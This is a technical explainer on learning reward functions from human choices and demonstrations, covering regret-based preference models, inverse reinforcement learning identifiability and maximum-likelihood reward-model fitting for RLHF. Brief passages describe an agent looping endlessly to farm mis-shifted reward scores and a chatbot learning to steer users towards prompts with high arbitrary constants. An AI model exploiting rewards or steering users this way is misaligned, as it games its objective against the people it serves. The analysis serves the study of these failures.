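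Choices based on regret may also carry more information than choices based on summed reward. In simulations where the learner assumed the same model that generated the choices, 30 choices were enough to learn a near-optimal policy in 83 of 100 random grid tasks under regret and 73 under summed reward. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91.

The regret model's main practical drawback is the computation it needs. Regret depends on the best policy for the reward being considered, so in principle the learner has to solve the task again each time it revises the reward. For the delivery task, Knox and colleagues approximated the solutions with policies they had computed in advance from 70 random reward functions. Larger tasks would need a better approximation.

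### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods that assume people compare summed reward work so well, even if people actually compare regret. The usual fitting procedure finds the scores for state-action pairs that best explain the choices. If people choose by regret, those scores estimate the optimal advantage, even if the developer calls them rewards. At the junction, the learner would score the pavement, lane and lawn at −3.5, 0 and −1. At the door, it would score handing over the parcel at 0 and leaving it on the step at −2.

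An agent that maximizes the sum of these scores still behaves correctly. The best action in every state scores 0 and all worse actions score less, so the highest total from any state is 0. The robot reaches this total by taking the lane and handing over the parcel. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best future total is always 0.

The optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ(s) = V*(s). For the pavement, this gives 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5.5 = −3.5. The shaping also helps the agent learn, because each score already includes the action's later consequences. In 100 simulated tasks, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

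This argument requires the highest score in every state to be exactly 0, so it can fail when the scores are estimated with error. Adding a constant to every score leaves choices between segments of equal length unchanged, so scores fitted to those choices may not meet this condition. On the grid where the agent loses 1 point per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2. If all the estimates are 1.5 too high, the scores become 1.5 and −0.5. The agent then gains 1 point each time it steps away and back, and if it doesn't discount future rewards, it will do this forever instead of going to the goal. If the estimates are too low, an agent can end a task that it should continue.

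Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared an agent that treated the estimates as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent did better by checking whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ended the task.

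Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem with the constant, but if people compare immediate rewards, it would send the robot at the junction down the pavement to the locked gate. A safer remedy is to count the time after a task ends as steps with zero reward, as described earlier. This brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

Knox and colleagues simulated choices based on summed reward and choices based on regret. A learner that wrongly assumed summed reward did better than one that wrongly assumed regret. A developer who doesn't know which of the two people compare therefore has some reason to keep the usual assumption of summed reward.

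### Replies in a conversation

A single reply from a chatbot is a one-step problem, so all four candidates predict the same choices between replies to the same prompt.

In a conversation of several turns, comparing immediate rewards can lead to different choices than comparing regret. Suppose a user asks a vague question. Guessing what the user meant earns 1 point now and leads to a next turn worth 1. Asking what the user meant earns nothing now but leads to an answer worth 3. With β = 1 and no discounting, a labeller prefers the clarifying question with probability 0.269 if they compare immediate rewards and 0.731 if they compare regret.

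In 2023, Knox and colleagues pointed out that conversational systems such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow were trained as if each turn were a separate one-step problem. This training ignores how a reply affects later turns if labellers compare immediate rewards, but it is correct if they compare regret, because the reply with the highest advantage is the best one for the whole conversation.

Whether labellers judge a reply's immediate reward or what it leads to starts to matter when a developer adds up scores over several turns. If labellers only compared replies to the same prompt, each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, and the chatbot could also learn to steer users towards prompts where that constant is high. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn avoids this problem, but is only right if labellers correctly judged what each reply would lead to.

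The delivery study is limited evidence about what such labellers do, because its participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, whereas a labeller has to imagine how the user will respond. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) wrote that, to their knowledge, training pipelines did not yet widely use multi-turn interactions. They expect the choice of preference model to matter more when developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

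### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret also gives misleading results when people have false beliefs about the environment. Someone who thinks the gate is open scores the pavement, lane and lawn at 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. A learner that assumes regret concludes the pavement is the best move. If it knows the gate is locked, it can explain that only by giving the pavement itself a high reward, which would be 6.5 if the other rewards stayed the same. The robot would then head for the locked gate, although the person wanted it to deliver the parcel.

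Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed the fourth candidate in the table to deal with this. They call it the *bootstrapped return*:

score = sum of rewards + V̂(end),

where V̂ is the person's own estimate of the value of the state in which the segment ends. The learner fits r and V̂ as two separate functions and then trains the agent on r alone. The false belief about the gate goes into V̂, where it does no harm.

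The learner cannot tell from choices between the pavement and the lane whether the pavement has a reward of 2 and a hoped-for future worth 4.5, or a reward of 6.5 and a hoped-for future worth 0. But if two segments end in the same state, V̂ cancels. The lane and the lawn both end at the door, so their log odds of 1 depend only on reward. The learner could also ask the person to compare arriving at the gate along the pavement with being at the gate, which is a segment of length zero. Without discounting, as in Marklund and Van Roy's model, the log odds would be 2, the pavement's true reward.

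The paper's main theorem assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences over endless futures, including gambles between them. It also assumes that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person may imagine the wrong dynamics and a poor policy, but the long-run behaviour they imagine must not depend on the starting point. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V̂ explains all the person's choices between segments, and in any such pair, r correctly describes the person's goals.

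The person's beliefs can affect the reward in such a pair because the proof subtracts the long-run average reward that the person expects from the reward at every step. Subtracting the same constant from every step doesn't change preferences between endless futures, but it could matter in a task that can end.

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether a learner that sees an unlimited number of the person's choices learns a reward that matches their goals.

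| What people compare | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes reward plus own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | yes | no | yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Reward plus own estimate | no | no | yes |

The method in the last column is the most robust because summed reward is the special case in which V̂ is zero everywhere, and the learner can also treat correct advantages as rewards. No method works in the third row because the false beliefs are already part of each step's score.

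The extra function makes learning slower. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-cell grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave at one edge and reappear at the opposite one. The learner recovered the same reward from both people, but it needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range. It needed fewer choices when the compared segments ended in the same state.

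These choices were all simulated. The delivery data support the idea that people consider the end state, but they also show some influence of the start state, which the bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the start state. This term is unnecessary when both options start in the same state, because it cancels.

### Can instructions change what people compare?

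A developer could try to get people to follow a particular model, instead of looking for the one that best describes them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the delivery task, again after teaching participants the rewards. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's summed reward or regret without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two scores and had them practise choosing by it. A follow-up gave people the same training and then tested them in a different game involving a spaceship. The last intervention changed only the wording of the question.

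The table shows how often people picked the option with the better score. Each arrow goes from the control group's rate to the rate in the group that the researchers steered towards that score.

| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with summed reward | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
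| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more choices than summed reward did. This supports the earlier finding, although many of the same researchers ran both studies and three of the four groups played the same delivery game.

Displaying the score had a large effect, but it requires knowing the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training is more practical, but its effect is harder to interpret because the question also changed. The trained groups answered questions such as which path had the highest "score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the question rather than the training.

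Training people to use regret made no difference in the new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, and people in that group did find it harder to concentrate than those trained on summed reward. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time. People trained on regret still agreed more with the rule they had learned, averaging 6.6 out of 7, versus 4.8 for those trained on summed reward.

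Wording alone had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards summed reward, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not make them follow regret more closely. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with. They hoped to move choices towards change in expected return, but the only statistically significant shift was towards regret. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to check what people compare afterwards.

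Most of the interventions also led to near-optimal policies more often when the learning algorithm modelled people's choices with the score they had been steered towards. The main exception was training people to use summed reward in the original game, which the researchers attribute to the undetermined constant. Most groups had only nine or ten people and no task involved text, so these results show that people's judgments can be influenced, but not how best to question people who label chatbot responses.

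Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect both choices based on summed reward and choices based on regret. Developers could learn from the first kind that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

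## Can the same rule recover rewards from watching someone act?

A developer can also learn a reward function without asking questions, by recording what a person does. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the robot's owner, who knows that the gate is locked, steers the robot by remote control for a thousand trips while it logs every state and action. The learner can use this log as evidence about the reward by applying the softmax rule to each action, treating it as a choice among all the actions available in that state.

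### Demonstrations as choices

Whoever steers the robot also gets the consequences of each move, so models of demonstrations put long-run value in the exponent:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / (sum of exp(βQ(s,a′)) over all actions a′ in s).

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses the optimal Q-function, which assumes the person will make no mistakes after the current move. Another common version assumes the person will keep choosing with the same noise. The difference is often small. For example, with β = 1, the owner takes the lane with probability 0.715 under the first version and 0.717 under the second.

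In a designed query, the learner chooses the options, knows which ones the person rejected and can repeat the question. In a demonstration, it has to guess the choice set and can't control which situations come up. In the owner's thousand trips, for example, the pavement appears only about 19 times. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis leave out the problem of choosing informative questions because they don't assume that the observer can influence the person's environment.

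### Every value function gives a reward that fits

From here on, β = 1. An *entropy-regularised* agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of its reward plus the entropy of its policy, −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), at each step. This extends the earlier cost model, with a uniform default, to many steps. V(s) is the highest expected total from state s, including the entropy.

1. The value of an action is its reward plus what follows: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].
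2. Within each state, the agent solves the same problem as before with Q in place of r. The solution is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln(sum of exp(Q(s,a))).
3. Taking logarithms and substituting the first equation gives

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

A learner can work out π and the transitions from a long enough log. If it also knows γ, the only unknown left is V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V can be any function. Suppose we pick any V and define r by the formula. Then Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s), and the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over actions is exp(V(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen V therefore satisfies step 2. With γ below 1, no other bounded function does, so an agent with this reward follows the observed policy.

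Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so one number per state remains unknown.

In the delivery task, V is zero once a trip has ended. At the door, the owner can hand over the parcel for 5 points or leave it on the step for 3, so V = ln(e⁵ + e³) = 5.13. With γ = 0.9, the three moves at the junction have Q-values of 2, 5.61 and 4.61, so V = 5.95 there. The table applies the formula twice, once with these values and once with V set to zero everywhere.

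| Action | Probability | Reward if V = 0 everywhere | Reward if V is 5.95 at the junction and 5.13 at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.019 | −3.95 | 2 |
| Cycle lane | 0.717 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Lawn | 0.264 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Hand over the parcel | 0.881 | −0.13 | 5 |
| Leave it on the step | 0.119 | −2.13 | 3 |

Both rewards produce exactly the same driving, although the pavement has the lowest reward of the three moves in one column and the highest in the other.

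This ambiguity is harmless if the task stays the same, because the two columns differ only by potential shaping. In both columns, taking the lane and handing over the parcel is worth 3.5 points more than taking the pavement. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that ln π, the reward obtained by setting V = 0, always gives the correct difference in value between two policies in the original environment. When choices within a state are based on immediate reward, one number per state is also left unknown, but this guarantee does not hold because the choices don't depend on where each move leads.

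The ambiguity does matter if the environment changes. Suppose someone unlocks the gate, so the pavement also leads to the door. The owner would now take the pavement with probability 0.665, but using ln π as the reward still gives a prediction of 0.019. Cao and colleagues connect this to a critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy.

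Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may also depend on the next state. They show that if β, γ and the dynamics are known, both versions of the softmax policy determine the reward up to exactly two kinds of change: potential shaping, and any change that preserves each action's average reward over its possible next states. A reward r(s,a) doesn't depend on the next state, so only potential shaping remains.

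### Mistakes or unseen reasons

Economists developed this model earlier under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. It extends McFadden's logit to decisions with future consequences. The model adds a Gumbel shock to each action's long-run value, and the person, who sees the shocks, picks the action with the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks have unit scale and mean zero, this person and the entropy-regularised agent choose each action with the same probability, so an observer cannot distinguish them from a log of states and actions.

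The two accounts differ on whether the robot should improve on its owner. Counting only the rewards in the right-hand column, the owner's driving earns an average of 4.96 points per trip, while always taking the lane and handing over the parcel earns 5.5. If the owner's other moves are mistakes, a robot that learns the reward does better than the owner. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report such improvements in their experiments.

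In the economists' model, though, the shocks are real costs and benefits missing from the log, such as a crowd in the cycle lane. The owner chooses optimally given what they see, and the average trip is worth 5.95 to them. A robot that always takes the lane does worse than the owner, but still better than a robot that copies how often the owner makes each choice without seeing the reasons.

### Fixing the reward of one action

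The classic application is John Rust's 1987 study of a bus depot whose manager decides, as mileage builds up, whether to replace an engine or keep it running. To evaluate a candidate reward, Rust's method solves the manager's whole decision problem. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this, because choice probabilities reveal differences in long-run value directly:

ln π(a|s) − ln π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀).

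Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that an analyst can recover the whole reward function if they know the reward of one reference action a₀ in every state. The following steps summarize Kang's version of the proof.

1. Applied to the reference action, the formula for r becomes V(s) = r(s,a₀) − ln π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows a₀.
2. Only V is unknown in this equation, and it has exactly one bounded solution.
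3. Putting that V back into the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Suppose the learner knows that crossing the lawn is worth 0 and handing over the parcel is worth 5. Then V at the door is 5 + 0.13 = 5.13, and V at the junction is 0 + 1.33 + 0.9 × 5.13 = 5.95. The right-hand column of the table uses these values, so the learner recovers the true rewards.

Economists often pick a reference action, such as doing nothing, keeping the status quo or taking an outside option, and set its reward to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these conventions and another that sets the average reward in each state to zero.

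Kang calls the reference action a normalization and not a restriction, since the model can still fit any behaviour. This holds in the environment where the behaviour took place, but a wrong reference value causes errors in other environments. If the learner sets the reward for handing over the parcel to 0 instead of 5, it can still fit the log from before the gate opened, so the mistake can't be detected from that log. But it infers a reward of −2.5 for the pavement and predicts that the owner will take the pavement on 2.2% of trips after the gate opens, when the true figure is 66.5%.

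### Watching in more than one environment

Another remedy is to watch the same person, or someone with the same reward, under different conditions. Suppose the owner keeps driving after the gate opens. The door works as before, so its value is unchanged. The log probability of the lane falls from −0.33 to −1.41, so the junction's value has risen by 1.07. The pavement's log probability still rises by 3.54, so the open gate must have added 3.54 + 1.07 = 4.61 to the pavement's value. This is the discounted value of reaching the door, so V at the door is 4.61/0.9, or 5.13 using unrounded figures. The formula then gives 5 and 3 for the two actions at the door.

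The constant at the junction stays unknown, which is harmless because every trip passes through the junction exactly once.

People with different discount factors can provide the same information. With the gate locked, the log odds of choosing the lane over the pavement are 3.61 for an owner with γ = 0.9 and 1.56 for an owner with the same rewards but γ = 0.5. The difference of 2.05 is 0.4 times the value of the door, so that value is again 5.13.

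Cao and colleagues prove that in infinite-horizon discounted tasks, behavior in two environments or under two discount factors determines the reward up to an additive constant, provided the two decision problems differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if some non-trivial potential in the first environment and some potential in the second turn the true reward into the same shaped reward.

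This remedy assumes that the reward is the same in both environments and that the people understand each one. The data can sometimes contradict the first assumption, because there are usually more equations than unknowns and there may be no reward that satisfies them all. Being able to test the assumption this way is an advantage over using a reference action.

As in the earlier two-state task, a finite log may not be enough to distinguish the possible rewards if the environments are too similar. Suppose the gate is open on only 1% of trips, and the owner doesn't find out whether it is open until they reach it. The log odds of pavement against lane then move by about 0.05, well below the standard error of about 0.23 when they are estimated from a thousand trips.

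### Restricting the form of the reward

The learner can also assume that the reward belongs to a smaller family, such as the state-only rewards that Fu and colleagues used. The delivery log rules out a state-only reward, because the owner took the lane about 717 times and the lawn about 264 times, although both lead to the door.

Even when such a reward fits, the log may not determine it. Cao and colleagues show that, for deterministic tasks, the log determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the person could have moved to either of them from the same state.

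A chessboard on which every move goes to a neighbouring square fails this test. Each move takes the piece from black to white or from white to black, so the person never chooses between a black square and a white one. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one doesn't change the person's choices. If a move into the edge of the board leaves the piece where it is, the person can choose between staying on a black square and moving to a white one, and the ambiguity disappears.

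A deadline can also help if the reward function doesn't change over time. As the deadline approaches, the person has less future reward to consider, so their choices shift even though the reward function stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that these shifts can determine a reward r(s,a) up to a constant. Their proof requires that the learner knows the reward for the final state, that every state is reachable after the same number of steps, and that different plans lead to sufficiently varied proportions of time in each state.

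### From recorded choices to a policy

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, brought dynamic discrete choice into preference-based reinforcement learning. Their data record the states a person visited and the actions the person chose, but include no rewards or comparison queries. The method has three stages.

1. Find the Q-function that makes the recorded actions most probable under the softmax rule.
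2. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value, and fit a reward function to the results.
3. Plan with that reward, but subtract a penalty from actions about which the data say little.

Because of the penalty, the records only need to cover what the best policy would do, not every possible action. For linear models, Li and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. This is also the standard rate when the learner can observe rewards.

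However, their bound includes a factor of eᴴ for a task of H steps, which is about 22,000 for ten steps, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. The factor arises because, under the softmax rule, a person may almost never take a bad action, which makes its value hard to estimate. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the factor.

To fix the unknown V, Li and colleagues assume an action a₀ with Q(s,a₀) = 0 in every state, whereas Magnac and Thesmar's condition concerns r(s,a₀). A zero Q-value means that the action and everything after it are worth nothing in total, which is harder to justify for an action such as waiting. If the assumption is false, the method learns a shaped reward. The shaping terms cancel if the agent discounts the future as the person does, but Li and colleagues allow the person to be short-sighted while the agent plans without discounting,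 and in that case the terms do not cancel. If the person is fully short-sighted (γ = 0), the error is again the state constant b(s).

### Values fitted to a language model's moves

These models can also be applied to a machine's choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, fitted a softmax model to the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The language model saw a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text and had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The data consisted of 3,194 moves (left, right, up or down) from 200 attempts.

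The fitted model gives every state a value g(s), a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations in that state. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(g(s′)), where s′ is the state the move leads to. Okcu and colleagues fitted one version to moves the language model had to make immediately and another to moves it made after writing out its reasoning. On states held out from fitting, the first version predicted 29.2% of moves and the second 45.2%. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%.

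Okcu and colleagues tested whether accuracy was low because the activations carried too little information about the task. They kept the activations but replaced the language model's moves with those of a planner that always takes a shortest route. The planner's moves were much easier to predict. In a separate test on a grid of four rooms, the same replacement raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained enough information to rank the moves correctly, but the language model's moves often did not reflect it. A value function that predicts fewer than half of those moves is still weak evidence about what the language model prefers.

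The fitted numbers are also values, not rewards. g(s′) combines the reward for reaching a state with everything expected afterwards, and the model doesn't separate the two. Okcu and colleagues caution that g is meaningful only for comparing the states a move could lead to, and should not be read as a distance to the goal. If someone moved the door to another wall, the old values could point the wrong way, just as ln π did when the gate opened.

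## How is the reward estimated from a finite set of choices?

Given a finite dataset, practitioners choose the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. With unlimited choices, a learner could instead calculate every reward gap from the log odds. The formulas below set β = 1.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Suppose the reward is the weighted sum of features used earlier, written θ·φ(s,a) for short. If the options in a query have features φ₁ to φ_K and the person picks option c, the log of the softmax probability is

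ln P(c) = θ·φ_c − ln(exp(θ·φ₁) + … + exp(θ·φ_K)).

If the picks are independent, the *log-likelihood* of the dataset is the sum of this expression over all queries. Differentiating the first term with respect to θ gives φ_c. Differentiating the second gives the features of every option, each weighted by its probability under the model. The gradient is therefore

sum over queries of (φ_c − [P(1)φ₁ + … + P(K)φ_K]).

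Each query's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood is the chosen option's features minus the average of all the options' features, weighted by the model's choice probabilities. These differences sum to zero where the likelihood is highest. For example, if one feature marks answers that contain a warning, and people picked 300 such answers, the fitted model also predicts 300 such picks.

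The Hessian of the log-likelihood is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model, summed over queries. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum is global. This argument requires the reward to be linear in the weights.

### One question asked a hundred times

Suppose a person picks option A over option B in 73 of 100 queries. If Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and σ is the logistic function, the gradient of the log-likelihood is 73 − 100σ(Δ). It equals zero when σ(Δ) = 0.73, so the estimated gap is ln(73/27) = 0.99. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature to get each step. Starting from Δ = 0, it gives 0.92, 0.993 and 0.995.

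The curvature at the maximum, 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, also gives the standard error, 1/√19.7 = 0.23. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.55 to 1.44, so the gap is still quite uncertain even after a hundred answers to one question.

If the person picks A all 100 times, the gradient is 100 − 100σ(Δ), which is positive at every finite gap, so the estimate diverges to infinity. A run of 100 has probability 0.16 at a gap of 4, 0.51 at a gap of 5 and more than 0.99 at a gap of 10. The data are still evidence against small gaps, since any gap below 3.5 would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

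Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for options that each have their own free reward. A unique, finite estimate exists if and only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. Chatbot data fail this test when each response appears in only one comparison, because every winner is undefeated. Sharing features between responses helps, but the estimate still diverges if some set of feature weights ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in every recorded pair. Such weights nearly always exist when a model has more features than comparisons, and the internal representation of Meta's language model LLaMA 70B has 8,192 features.

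A common way to keep the estimate finite is to subtract a penalty on the squared rewards from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to starting from a normal prior. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior. If one option wins all 100 comparisons with another, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 on the reward gap gives an estimated gap of 3.4, while a standard deviation of 2 gives 4.5.

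### Why lopsided pairs reveal little about the size of a gap

Each pick adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability that A wins. Statisticians call this quantity the *Fisher information*.

| True gap | A wins | Information per pick | Picks for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 5,662 |
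| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 40,543 |

The logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps. Widening a gap from 4 to 5 raises the better option's chance of being picked from 98.2% to 99.3%, which changes about one pick in 90. A few picks are therefore enough to tell which option is better, but estimating the size of a large gap takes thousands.

With several features, the information from a pair is p(1 − p) times the matrix xxᵀ, where p is the probability that one option is chosen over the other and x is the difference between their features. Liu and colleagues conclude that a pair is informative when its options' features differ a lot but the outcome is still uncertain. These aims conflict because a larger difference in features usually makes the outcome more predictable. With a single feature of weight 1, the information about the weight is zero when the options are identical and greatest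 when their features differ by 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time.

### Fitting a neural network

Reward models for chatbots learn their features instead of using fixed ones. Liu and colleagues describe the usual design as a pretrained language model whose final output layer developers replace with one that gives a single number. The developers then train all the parameters together on small batches of comparisons. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

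−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is the negative log-likelihood of the pick. The gradient widens the gap between the two scores with a strength of 1 − σ(gap). If the model already scores the preferred answer about the South African president one point higher, the loss is 0.31 and the strength is 0.27. At a gap of 4 the strength falls to 0.02, and at a gap of −4 it is 0.98. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore have the most influence, including any that a labeller got wrong by accident.

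The problem is no longer convex, so the result can depend on where training starts and when it stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true parameters still minimize the loss with unlimited data. Their error bound for finite data is weaker because, for nonlinear rewards, it includes a term that does not shrink as the data grow. They leave open whether this term can be removed.

Christiano and colleagues fitted this kind of model to choices between clips in 2017. They counted "equally good" as half a win for each clip and discarded pairs that people could not compare. They also trained several networks, each on a random resample of the data. Disagreement between them gives a rough measure of uncertainty. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, points out that fitting the reward while the agent is still learning complicates the agent's task, because the reward it is learning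 to maximize keeps changing.

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its developers trained it on the data only once, because more passes quickly led to overfitting. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Each training batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

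The developers put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch. Lambert explains that scattering these correlated pairs across batches causes overfitting. Averaging the loss within each prompt keeps a prompt with nine ranked responses (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as one with four (six pairs). Grouping also saves computation, because the model can score each of the nine responses once instead of scoring two responses for every pair.

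The best number of passes can depend on the test. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between texts. Two passes gave better accuracy on held-out MultiPref data, while three gave better results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

### Full rankings or separate pairs

The InstructGPT paper treats a ranking of nine responses as 36 pairwise comparisons. The alternative is to maximize the Plackett–Luce log-likelihood of the whole ranking, which is also concave when the reward is linear in its parameters.

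The two methods assign different probabilities to the same answer. At the junction, the order pavement, lane, lawn has probability 0.486 under Plackett–Luce, while multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. The product treats the pairs as independent, so it assigns a total probability of 0.127 to circular answers that no ranking can contain, such as pavement over lane, lane over lawn and lawn over pavement.

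Splitting the data into pairs still leads to the right rewards. Under Plackett–Luce, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model, so its expected contribution to the gradient is zero at the true rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that both splitting and the full likelihood converge, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance with enough data. Their error bound for the full likelihood is worse, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

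Their simulations support the comparison of variances. They drew features and weights at random in three dimensions and gave each method between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options. Both methods' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had smaller errors, and its advantage was greater with nine options than with four.

The advantage is easy to calculate when all the options are equally good. The table uses standard large-sample formulas to give the number of independent comparisons, spread evenly over the same options, that provide as much information as one ranking.

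| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth under the full likelihood | Worth when split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 comparisons | 3.6 comparisons |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 comparisons | 10.8 comparisons |

Splitting rankings of nine into pairs therefore requires about 14% more rankings for the same accuracy. This loss is modest, but a developer who treated the 36 pairs as independent would calculate standard errors only 55% of their true size. Picking just the best of nine gives as much information as 1.8 pairwise comparisons, so most of the information in a full ranking comes from the order of the other eight.

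*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) extends the theory to the case where the number of options grows with the data. Full and split likelihoods both give consistent estimates with approximately normal errors, and the choice between them trades statistical efficiency against computation. Splitting requires only that the pair probabilities follow the logistic curve, so it can recover the right rewards even if people do not build their rankings by repeated softmax picks.

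### What the error bound contains

For pairs, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √[(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²],

where θ̂ is the estimate and θ* the true list of weights. The left-hand side is a distance that depends on the queries. When λ is zero, it is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gap, averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on the bound |
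|---|---|---|
| n | number of comparisons | four times the data halves the bound when λ is negligible |
| d | number of features | more weights require more data |
| δ | chance that the bound fails | only a logarithmic effect |
| γ | information per pick at the largest gap the model allows | large possible gaps make the bound much worse |
| λ | small number that makes the distance count every direction | adds λB² under the root |
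| B | limit on the size of the weights | matters through λB² and γ |
| C | a constant the theorem does not specify | prevents the bound from giving an actual error |

The symbol γ is the value of p(1 − p), from the earlier table, at the largest possible reward gap. If no feature vector is longer than L, each reward lies between −LB and LB, so the largest possible gap is 2LB. The lemma gives γ for a gap of LB, but the proof uses 2LB. Allowing gaps of up to 6 instead of 2 reduces γ from 0.105 to 0.0025 and makes the bound about 43 times larger. Actual errors will usually grow less than this, because most pairs in a dataset have gaps below the maximum.

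### A good average fit with a bad policy

The bound limits the average error over the pairs people compared, but a policy may choose actions that rarely appeared in those comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one state, four actions and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The table covers a case with 1,000 comparisons, 999 between a₁ and a₂ and one between a₂ and a₃.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate if a₂ beats a₃ | Pessimistic score |
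|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.07 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.17 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The 999 comparisons determine the second weight well, because a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature. The table takes that estimate to be exactly 0.1. The first weight depends entirely on the single comparison, in which the person picks a₂ with probability 0.269, even though a₃ is better by a full point. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the model permits, which is 1.36 when the weights must sum to zero and B = 2. The agent then picks a₁ and loses a full point compared with a₄.

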